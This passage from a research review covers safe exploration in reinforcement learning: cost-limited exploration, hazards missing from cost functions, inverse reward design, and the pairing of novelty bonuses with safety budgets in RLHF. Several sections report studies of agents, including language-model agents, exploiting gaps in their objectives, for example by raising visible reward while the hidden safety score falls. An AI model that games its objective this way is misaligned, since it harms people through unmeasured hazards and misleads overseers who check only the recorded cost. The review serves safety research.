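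COX-Q, a new method, limits how far an exploratory action may depart from the action the policy would choose. Suppose the cost budget is 10, the predicted cost is 8, and each unit of departure adds 4 to the predicted cost. The agent may depart by at most (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5 units. When the predicted cost is over the budget, the agent may explore only in directions that don't raise the estimated cost or lower the estimated reward. The algorithm also shrinks the maximum departure when recent costs have been too high.

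Li, Kooij and Spaan compared three agents with the same type of critic: one with no added exploration, one with ORAC's exploration and one with COX-Q's. In running tasks with speed limits, both kinds of exploration raised the safety cost during training, but COX-Q kept it below the budget. In navigation tasks with scattered hazards, the three agents performed about equally. The critics underestimated cost early in training, and the agents exceeded the budget with or without added exploration. They conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are rare.

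They also trained cars in a traffic simulator for 512,000 steps. The table compares the two exploration methods, again with the same type of critic:

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training, ORAC | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q | Collisions in 2,000 tests, ORAC | Collisions in 2,000 tests, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 | 1,665 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 3,589 | 1,123 | 18 | 12 |
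| T-junction | 3,837 | 1,794 | 28 | 21 |

The final policies had similar numbers of collisions, but ORAC's exploration caused two to three times as many unsafe events in training. This is good evidence that how an agent explores affects harm during learning. It is weaker evidence about the earliest episodes, because the counts exclude the first 5,120 steps and each method had only one run. Li, Kooij and Spaan also acknowledge that COX-Q doesn't control cost effectively early in training, when its critics are unreliable.

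A few other experiments come close, including Aydeniz and colleagues' test with six rovers. In another, As and colleagues kept ActSafe's safety method and compared an uncertainty bonus with random actions and with pursuing reward alone, but the safety limit applied only after the warm-up.

Tomilin and colleagues varied the reward for choosing actions at random, which encourages exploration without paying for novelty. These are the results for the standard multiplier method after 300 million steps, averaged over three runs:

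| Weight on randomness | Pushing a block: reward | Pushing a block: cost | Reaching with an arm: reward | Reaching with an arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 24.6 | 11.8 | 32.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 25.6 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 25.0 | 117.3 | 24.3 |

More exploration greatly increased reward, while the cost stayed near the budget of 25 or fell towards it. This fits the theory that β changes the agent's behavior within the budget but not the budget itself. But these costs come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the more exploratory agents did more harm at the start.

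### What each method offers at the start

The useful guarantees in the table below all depend on something the designer supplies before training. A safety filter may also have to stay on after training, as the earlier tests of shields and filters suggested. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), every training approach led to violations when the filter was off, and agents trained without the filter received less reward when the researchers added it later.

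| Method | Guarantee for the first episodes | What the designer must supply | Results in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | None | The size of the penalty | Final cost within budget in half of CRAX's task versions |
| Adjustable multiplier | None | A budget and step sizes | Over budget while the CRAX humanoid learned to walk, within it at the end |
| Log barrier | Every policy within budget, with high probability | A feasible first policy, careful step sizes and enough data | A version without these precautions ended over the limit in three of four tasks |
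| Pessimistic costs from counts | Every policy within budget, with high probability | A safe baseline policy with a known cost | OptPess-LP and DOPE had no violations in three small tasks |
| Pessimistic costs from a learned model | Every policy within budget in expectation, if the error bars are right | A safe policy and reliable error bars | SOOPER stayed within the limit in five simulated tasks; ActSafe's camera-based agents needed an unprotected warm-up |
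| Cautious cost critic | A bound too loose to be useful | A failure signal | Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agents brought failures below the limit after about 500 episodes |
| Memory of dangerous states | None while the memory is empty | A cost signal, or recorded dangers | Gao and colleagues found fewer violations than with earlier methods |
| Cost-limited exploration | None while the critics are unreliable | A budget | Li, Kooij and Spaan counted a third to a half as many unsafe events as with ORAC |
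| Shield with a known model | A limit on risk from the first step | A correct model of the possible outcomes | Carr and colleagues' shielded agents had no violations in 5,000 episodes per task |
| Shield with a learned model | Little, because the first shield has no data | A list of possible outcomes | In Brorholt and colleagues' tests, up to 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the final policies |
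| Safety filter | The limit holds from the first step, if the model and safety condition are right | A model and a safety condition, or data to learn them | Dalal and colleagues' layer had no violations in evaluation, after 1,000 unprotected episodes of data collection |
| Human supervisor | As good as the person's judgement and reactions | Hours of attention | No catastrophes in two Atari games, compared with more than 10,000 in each without supervision |

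## What happens when the cost function leaves hazards out?

A safety budget limits only the harm that the cost signal c records. If a robot's cost function covers wet floors and stairs but omits an open lift shaft, driving into the shaft adds nothing to c. A policy that does so in every episode is feasible, and its final cost, cost rate, worst-episode cost and cumulative overshoot can all be zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early AI safety research agenda, considers it unlikely that designers can hard-code protection against every possible failure. Some hazards are therefore likely to be left out, and a curiosity reward may lead the agent into them because it encourages visits to unfamiliar states.

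### How a constraint redirects curiosity

A constraint can make the agent visit hazards that the cost function leaves out more often. Suppose a building has 50 unexplored zones. Thirty are hazards with a cost label, and 4 of the 20 unlabelled zones are also harmful. The agent makes 1,000 exploratory visits, spread evenly over the zones it may enter.

| | No constraint | Budget of zero |
|---|---|---|
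| Visits per permitted zone | 20 | 50 |
| Visits to labelled hazards | 600 | 0 |
| Visits to harmful zones without a label | 80 | 200 |
| All harmful visits | 680 | 200 |
| Recorded cost | 600 | 0 |

The constraint reduces harmful visits by 71%, but visits to unlabelled hazards rise 2.5 times. The recorded cost leaves out those hazards, so the agent looks perfectly safe to a designer who checks that cost.

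The benefit also depends on how harmful the unlabelled hazards are. If a visit to an unlabelled hazard does h times as much damage as a visit to a labelled one, total damage is 600 + 80h without the constraint and 200h with it. Above h = 5, the constraint increases total damage. Loosening the budget doesn't change this threshold, because each visit that the budget diverts from a labelled hazard goes to an unlabelled zone, where it has a one in five chance of doing harm.

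The example assumes that the agent knows all the labels in advance, that every permitted zone attracts it equally and, most importantly, that the amount of exploration is fixed. The last assumption suits an agent that maximises entropy without a task, because it has to spend its time somewhere. In the three-room example, the budget reduced such an agent's time in room C and increased its time in room B from 33 steps to 45.

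An agent with a task can return to it instead. At β = 1, the three-room agent spent its remaining 90 steps earning task reward in room A. The bonus in room B is worth more than the task reward only when β is above 2.5. If B contained an unlabelled hazard, raising β past that point would increase the harm without changing the recorded cost.

Redirection also weakens if the agent's curiosity runs out. Suppose the agent loses interest in each zone after visiting it 20 times. It eventually makes 80 visits to unlabelled hazards with or without the constraint, but it makes them sooner with the constraint. After 400 visits in total, the constrained agent has made all 80, compared with only 32 for the unconstrained agent.

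The effect can reverse if labelled hazards block the way to unlabelled ones. If 3 of the 4 unlabelled harmful zones lie behind labelled hazards, the constrained agent can reach 17 zones, one of them harmful. It visits that zone about 59 times, while without a constraint it would make 80 visits to unlabelled harmful zones.

### Unknown costs and missing costs

An unknown cost is much easier to handle if the agent will eventually observe it, because the agent can use pessimistic estimates until data arrive. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* extends its safety guarantee to unknown cost functions this way, by learning a model of the cost with its own error bars. This approach fails for an unlabelled hazard, because every visit records a cost of zero.

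*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards that are missing from the cost function from hazards whose cost the agent underestimates. An agent that stays within its predicted cost limit may still cause harm, because the prediction may be wrong or the limit may not cover every relevant harm. Better predictions can correct an underestimated cost, but they can't add a hazard that the cost function leaves out.

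*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example of a case in between, where the environment reports the cost but the agent's model fails to predict it. The cost budget is zero. A safe action has no reward and no cost, and an unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's data contained no unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of zero for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The real cost then raises the multiplier λ after every round, but the policy does not change, because even at λ = 1,000 the unsafe action's predicted value is 1 − 1,000 × 0 = 1.

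In that case, the designer can at least notice that the multiplier keeps rising and retrain the model on the recorded violations. If a hazard has no cost signal, the multiplier stays at zero too.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that sometimes can't see their reward, for instance because a supervisor has left the room. If a reward is never visible, the count of observations stays at zero, so an ordinary bonus never fades and the agent keeps going back. The paper's algorithm therefore makes enough attempts to observe each reward, then assumes that any it has never seen has the lowest possible value.

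In their illustration, the agent has three possible actions. One leads to a snake, one to gold, and one to something the agent can never see, which might be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent chooses the gold. This is the best policy for the worst case, but the agent misses the chest if there is one.

The method depends on the agent knowing when an observation is missing. Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the agent receives either the true reward or a marker for "unobserved", and they explicitly exclude a monitor that always returns zero. A cost function that omits a hazard acts like that monitor, because it returns zero for the hazard instead of marking it as unobserved. Designers could reduce this problem by reporting "no reading" wherever their sensors or rules don't apply. If the 20 unlabelled zones carried that marker, a pessimistic agent would eventually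 avoid all of them, including the 16 harmless ones.

Some costs are visible only if the agent acts to observe them. In several test tasks in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent must accept a penalty to see its reward. An agent that starts avoiding this penalty too early never learns which outcomes are good or bad.

### Evidence from incomplete objectives

Several experiments show that agents exploit what their objective leaves out. In the specification tasks of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent sees a reward, but the researchers evaluate it with a hidden score that also counts safety. Two standard learning algorithms earned high reward but did poorly on the hidden score in four tasks. In one of these, a box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it into a corner can't be undone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that agents trained without any safety incentive often acted unsafely in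 more complex environments.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested agents on the box task with and without warnings about the hazard. The agents were language models that wrote a plan, saw the result and revised their written rules. The direct route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, and a short detour earns 43 on both. Agents that saw only the reward typically ended with a hidden score of 35. Agents that also received a one-bit warning for each dangerous step typically found the detour within two rounds of practice.

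Gallego also added false alarms to as many as half of the harmless steps, which lowered the hidden score by an average of 15% across five tasks. Every real danger still set off a warning, so the test doesn't show what happens when some hazards don't.

More training on the visible reward doesn't solve the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the gridworlds, and the gap between visible reward and hidden score widened. The models settled on a rewarding strategy before they discovered a safer one. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a reward for randomness fixed this.

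The closest evidence for redirection comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The paper tested nine flawed reward functions across four simulated settings, training agents of different sizes on each function. One function monitored traffic speed only near a motorway merge, although the true goal covered everyone's commute. As the agents became more capable, their true reward dropped sharply. A flawed objective doesn't always do damage, however. Five of the nine functions lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly.

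In most of these cases, the flawed reward and the true one were strongly correlated, even when the agents were exploiting the difference. A designer could therefore miss the problem even after checking that recorded cost usually rises and falls with real harm. Pan and colleagues also cite a hide-and-seek experiment with no penalty for leaving the play area, in which the hiding agents learned to run away endlessly.

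Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, the things a person values compete for limited resources, and a robot maximises an objective that includes only some of those things. If the robot's optimisation converges, everything the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. The limited resources play the same role as the fixed 1,000 visits, because one thing can improve only if another gets worse.

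None of these studies combined an exploration bonus, a safety budget and an unlabelled hazard. Agents are known to exploit gaps in their objectives, but the claim that a safety constraint steers curiosity into those gaps still rests on argument rather than experiment. A simple, direct test would be to remove the cost labels from a few hazards in a navigation task and count how often the agent visits those hazards at several values of β, with and without a budget.

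### Treating the objective as evidence

One response is for the agent to doubt that its objective is complete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose a function that works well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(k · V)

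Here V is the expected true reward of a robot that follows the written function in that training environment, and k measures how competent the designer is.

Suppose the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. The robot never touches lava there, so V is the same whether lava is worth 0, −10 or +10. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the written reward, and all three values remain as plausible as before. It plans for the worst plausible value, −10, and avoids lava.

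Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world whose test maps were 5% lava. Robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier that knew only the familiar terrain types. The robot then had to reason from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to infer what to doubt about the reward.

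The drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. This conflicts with curiosity because new terrain has the largest bonus but also the worst plausible value. A bonus of 1 can't outweigh a possible −10, and a bonus above 10 would also send the robot into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

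The method also requires that the true reward be among the possibilities the robot considers, and that the hazard be new to the robot. If the lift shaft was already in the training building and the robot's route there passed through it, the method treats that route as evidence that the designer approves.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Another response, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is to infer the missing costs from experts who already avoid the hazards. The difficulty is that experts leave some places unvisited because they are forbidden and others because there is nothing to gain there. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) separate the two by training an agent on the known task reward and comparing its behaviour with the demonstrations. If the agent keeps doing something that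 the experts don't, the cost of that behaviour goes up.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives exact conditions for assigning a cost to an action. Its method looks for the fewest costs that explain the experts' behaviour, so an action the experts avoid needs an extra cost only if it would have earned more task reward than what they did.

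Constraints inferred from expert behavior may leave out the hazards that only a curious agent would encounter. Suppose experts always take 20 seconds to reach a door, although a shortcut through a storeroom would take 12. They must have a reason to avoid the storeroom, so it gets a cost. A detour through the cellar would take 40 seconds, which is enough to explain why the experts never go there, so the cellar gets no extra cost even if it contains an open shaft. A task-driven agent has no reason to go there either, but an exploration bonus gives it one.

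Adding the bonus to the reward used for inference doesn't solve this. Every new room would then look attractive, so every room the experts skipped would look forbidden. Demonstrations by people who were exploring, such as safety inspectors, would be more informative.

Yue and colleagues also let the agent explore to learn the constraints. Their first algorithm, BEAR, explores to reduce an upper bound on the error in the estimated costs. The second, PCSE, explores only with policies from a set that should still contain the best one, and it clearly outperformed other exploration strategies in their tests. Their proofs bound the number of samples the algorithms need, but not the harm done while collecting them. The agent also learns more precisely what the demonstrations imply, but this still doesn't assign a cost to the cellar.

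### Permitting only listed regions

A designer can instead list the places where the agent may go and forbid everything else, without needing to know what is dangerous outside. The CRAX cost for leaving a permitted area, which Tomilin and colleagues call a boundary constraint, works this way. A shield or filter can block even the first crossing, but a multiplier can't.

The list of approved zones has to be correct, and each mistake is more serious when the list is short. If someone inspects the 20 unlabelled zones and approves 10 that are all harmless, the agent does no harm. If one of the 10 is harmful, the agent visits it 100 times, compared with 20 times without any constraint. The list also doesn't prevent harmful behaviour inside approved zones, such as knocking over a vase in a permitted room.

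The main drawback is that the agent can't discover anything outside the list. Cohen and colleagues mention a softer version that allows only actions that will probably lead to states similar to those already observed. The region can then grow, but the result depends on how similarity is measured. If the measure is based on appearance, for example, a lift shaft with its doors open may count as similar to a doorway.

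### Asking people about new states

Designers can also leave the cost function unfinished and have an evaluator judge new situations as they arise. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the agent practises for a round, and the evaluator then labels stretches of its behaviour as safe or unsafe. To save effort, the evaluator sees only episodes with enough states that earlier feedback didn't cover, so requests for labels fall as the agent encounters fewer new states. In standard safety tasks and simulated driving, agents trained this way performed almost as well as agents that knew the true cost function.

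A person can often recognise a danger without being able to write a rule for it in advance, which is an advantage over a fixed cost function. However, the evaluator's labels arrive only after the agent has made its visits. In the example with 20 unlabelled zones, an agent that makes 50 visits per round makes about 10 harmful ones before it receives the first labels. This is still far fewer than 200, provided that the evaluator recognises all four hazards and the agent then avoids them.

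The evaluator marks a whole stretch as unsafe if any part of it is, so harmless places near a hazard can also get a cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost never understates the true one if the feedback covers every state. The proof doesn't apply to places the agent has never visited.

Asking people about imagined behaviour lets an agent learn which states are unsafe without ever visiting them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which introduced ReQueST, tested this in a two-dimensional navigation task. The learned reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in a separate set of recordings, although the agent had visited no unsafe states during training. Methods that used feedback only on states the agent had visited learned little about unsafe states, because the agent seldom reached them in training. Agents trained with those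 methods often crashed when deployed.

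## Are exploration bonuses and safety constraints combined in training language models?

Exploration bonuses help language models solve hard problems and safety budgets limit harmful responses, but researchers mostly train models with them in separate projects. At least one method combines the two and has theoretical guarantees, though no published experiment appears to have measured how the strength of a bonus affects harm under a safety budget.

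### What changes when the policy writes text

A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is usually one response. The model has to learn which responses earn reward, but not where its actions lead, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text.

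A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but for open-ended requests developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to a reference model, typically its version from before RLHF.

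The safety cost usually comes from a second learned model that predicts how harmful a response is, because harm in text is hard to define by a rule. A robot's designer, by contrast, can define the cost as time spent in a hazard zone.

### Counting reasoning steps

Almost every long text is new, so exact counts are useless. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates approximate counts with coin flips. Each time its method, MERCI, encounters a text, it flips 20 coins, records each result as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the text. The flips are random, so the network's best prediction for a text seen n times is the average of each coin's n results. The square of that average is about 1/n, so MERCI can use it to estimate n. Because the network generalises, similar texts share their counts.

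Left alone, such a bonus can encourage aimless writing. MERCI therefore filters it in three steps:

1. Keep only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each response, for example the top half.
2. Among these, keep runs of neighbouring tokens and drop isolated ones.
3. Drop content that doesn't help with the task, such as rare characters written only to earn the bonus.

MERCI then measures how many standard deviations each response's bonus lies above the average for the same prompt. These relative scores stay the same if every bonus for a prompt halves as the texts become familiar, so the bonus doesn't fade by itself as a count-based bonus normally would.

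A cap limits the novelty bonus to a fraction of the training signal's size. With a cap of 20%, the bonus can raise a correct answer's signal from 1 to at most 1.2, and a wrong answer's from −1 to at most −0.8. The model therefore never learns to repeat a wrong answer just because it is novel. But when every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the signals are zero, so the cap is zero and the bonus disappears, even though exploration is most needed on such prompts.

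On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths competition, the bonus raised the share solved at least once in 256 attempts from 50% to 60%. It raised average accuracy across six maths benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%. In a test of writing database queries, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 94.6% to 82.9%. With MERCI, the share fell only to 85.6%.

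Other methods limit curiosity in similar ways. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, and *CDE* (2025) caps a surprise bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. These limits keep curiosity from interfering with the task, but they don't prevent harm, because a novel response that completes the task in a harmful way can still receive the bonus.

### Bonuses that favour familiar responses

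Some bonuses for RLHF fail to encourage exploration at all. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine methods that train the reward model to be optimistic. The reward model has to fit people's comparisons while also making this quantity large:

max over policies (expected reward − penalty for leaving the reference model)

The exploration bonus is meant to give high scores to responses that nobody has tried. With the most common penalty, KL divergence, the reward model can instead add the same amount to every response's score. This raises the bonus without changing how responses compare with each other, so the language model learns the same policy as it would without a bonus.

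With some other penalties, the bonus favors familiar responses over rare ones, which is the opposite of its purpose. Suppose the language model currently gives two responses the same probability, but the reference model gives one 40% and the other 0.1%. Under a penalty based on Hellinger distance, the bonus pushes the familiar response up 20 times as strongly as the rare one. Earlier methods often worked anyway because their software used approximations that departed from the theory.

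The General Exploratory Bonus corrects this by rewarding the language model for giving less probability to responses that the reference model often produces, which leaves more for rare ones. To avoid suppressing good responses, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that lost a comparison.

With the KL penalty, three versions of the bonus raised one model's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%. The gain was larger after training on maths problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts, with the share of test problems solved within 16 attempts rising from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. The bonus worked best at between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main training loss.

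### A budget for harmful responses

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the constrained MDP to language models. They asked people to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

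Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost and adjust a multiplier λ as the model trains. Unlike a robot's budget, this average includes negative scores, which can offset the positive scores of harmful responses. For example, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores 8 average −0.1, so the harmful response fits within a limit of zero. An adjustable safety margin tightens the limit, but negative scores can still offset positive ones.

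After three rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Part of this improvement may come from new training prompts, because from the second round on, researchers found and added requests that still produced harmful responses. Seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than the multiplier, which was adjusted during training.

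These figures describe finished models, and the multiplier does not guarantee safety even for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out this gap and provides a statistical guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) adds a second budget for refusals, which stops a model from meeting its harm budget by refusing everything.

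### Comparing responses within a group

Many recent methods, including MERCI, use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this scoring can distort a multiplier. Suppose reward and cost vary independently within a group, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the algorithm first computes r − λc and then divides by the standard deviation of the result, it gives these weights:

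| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

More than tripling λ barely increases the weight on cost and mostly reduces the weight on reward. Standardising reward and cost separately before combining them preserves λ's intended effect. *ExTra* adds its novelty reward after standardisation for a similar reason.

In a driving benchmark, Girgis and colleagues required the car to stay on the drivable area in 99% of scenes. The model started at 78.9% and reached 92.8% with separate standardisation and 88.7% without it, both short of the target.

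Group scores can also fail to penalise harmful responses early in training. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and all 16 responses to a prompt are harmful, they all have the same cost. The standardised cost is then zero for all 16, so no value of λ can push the model away from them.

### Training a robot model in imagination

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model practises inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see. One network scores progress on the task, and another predicts the probability of colliding with an obstacle at each step. The constraint is a limit of 0.2 on the average of an attempt's 16 highest collision probabilities.

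For each of four groups of simulated tasks, the collision data came from 750 attempts with collisions and 750 without. Training the policy then required no further collisions, simulated or real. On the main simulated benchmark, the robot completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. With obstacles in new places, its lead was negligible (49.62% compared with 49.50%).

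In a sensitivity test on one task, the best starting value of λ, 0.2, led to success in 74% of attempts, but only 58% of attempts succeeded without a collision. Starting at 0.6 reduced collision-free success to 26%. The starting value mattered because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor one. The paper reports an average predicted cost of 0.101 for the selected model, about half the budget, and warns that this doesn't establish that the real robot meets its safety limit.

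### Staying within the limit throughout training

A multiplier lets the model exceed its budget before the penalty catches up. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs stays within the limits. The algorithm uses a log barrier, as Ni and Kamgarpour's does, but learns only from people's judgements. Each round has three steps:

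1. People judge whether the current model's responses are acceptable. The algorithm uses these judgements to estimate how far the model is from each limit, and takes the cautious end of the estimate.
2. Slightly altered copies of the model answer the same prompts. People compare their responses with the originals, which shows which changes improve helpfulness or harmlessness.
3. The algorithm updates the model, but never by enough to use up more than half of the remaining distance to any limit.

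The guarantee also covers the altered copies. It requires a starting model known to be within every limit and a known formula linking people's judgements to the underlying scores. The designer must also know how quickly the scores can change with the model's parameters. Near the limits, there must be a change to the model that would move it away from all of them at once. The limits apply to average scores, so individual responses can still be harmful.

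"Exploration" here means testing small random changes to the model, not seeking novelty. Still, the cap on each update doesn't grow with the reward, so a large exploration bonus shouldn't be able to push the model over a limit in one update. This is an inference from the formula, since Chen and colleagues didn't include a bonus.

The new method was tested on a language model with 3 billion parameters, but only 8 adjustable parameters were trained. Over three runs, none of its policies exceeded the limit, while 43.5% of the policies from a multiplier method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the new method and to 2.94 with the multiplier method.

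Safety throughout training required about 157 million judgements, all of them simulated. Each of the 300 rounds used 1,024 responses and, for each of two questions, 512 comparisons, with 256 judges per item. In theory, halving the final error can require 256 times as many judgements.

### Combining a bonus with a budget

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) combines exploration bonuses with safety constraints. Its method first trains a model on comparisons of helpfulness, then trains a second model on comparisons of harm, using the first model's probabilities in place of a separate reward model. A multiplier enforces a limit on expected cost.

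With a fixed set of comparisons, the method's guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible responses. An online version adds exploration bonuses that lead the model to write the kinds of responses the data lack, then collects comparisons of them. Du and colleagues prove that this removes the dependence on the original data. Their main guarantees concern the policy that the algorithm outputs, not the harm in responses written during training.

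Adding a bonus to an existing method could also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer is judged more helpful but less harmless than a refusal. If the General Exploratory Bonus used only the helpfulness comparison, the refusal would be the losing response, and if the reference model often refuses, the bonus would make refusals less likely. A safety budget would then have to counteract the bonus. Li and colleagues tested only general helpfulness and maths, so their results don't show whether this happens.

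### Harm that stays in training

Exceeding a safety limit early in training is much less serious for many language models than for a robot, because a harmful response that goes only to a scoring program hurts nobody, while a robot that drives down the stairs is damaged immediately. A Lagrange multiplier that adjusts slowly may therefore be acceptable for these models if the final model is safe.

Violations during training can still matter. Chen and colleagues note that people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy a model before its training ends. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers had to read the responses, and Dai and colleagues held regular in-person meetings to support the workers' mental health. If a model can send real messages or control a real machine during training, early violations matter as much as they do for robots.

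### When the cost model is wrong about new text

A bonus may also favour responses that the cost model misjudges. This is an inference that none of the studies above tests. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe responses was 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Those tests used responses similar to the training data, whereas a curiosity bonus would push the language model towards less familiar ones.

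Suppose the cost model catches 85% of harmful responses in familiar text but only 50% in unfamiliar text, and raises no false alarms. If it flags 2% of responses as harmful, the true share is about 2.4% when all the harm is in familiar text and 4% when it is all in unfamiliar text. The reported cost is the same in both cases, so λ doesn't change. *Safety as a Budget* states that its budget acts on the rate the scorer reports.

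The constraint could make this worse, as with hazards that a robot's cost function leaves out, because novel harmful responses that the cost model misses receive the bonus without the penalty. In text, though, these gaps can occur in all kinds of responses and are hard to list in advance.

The bonus could also help find these gaps. Developers could send the responses with the largest bonuses to human reviewers and retrain the cost model on the reviewers' labels before the language model learns from those responses. Repeating this at several values of β would show whether stronger curiosity leads to more harm that the cost model misses.
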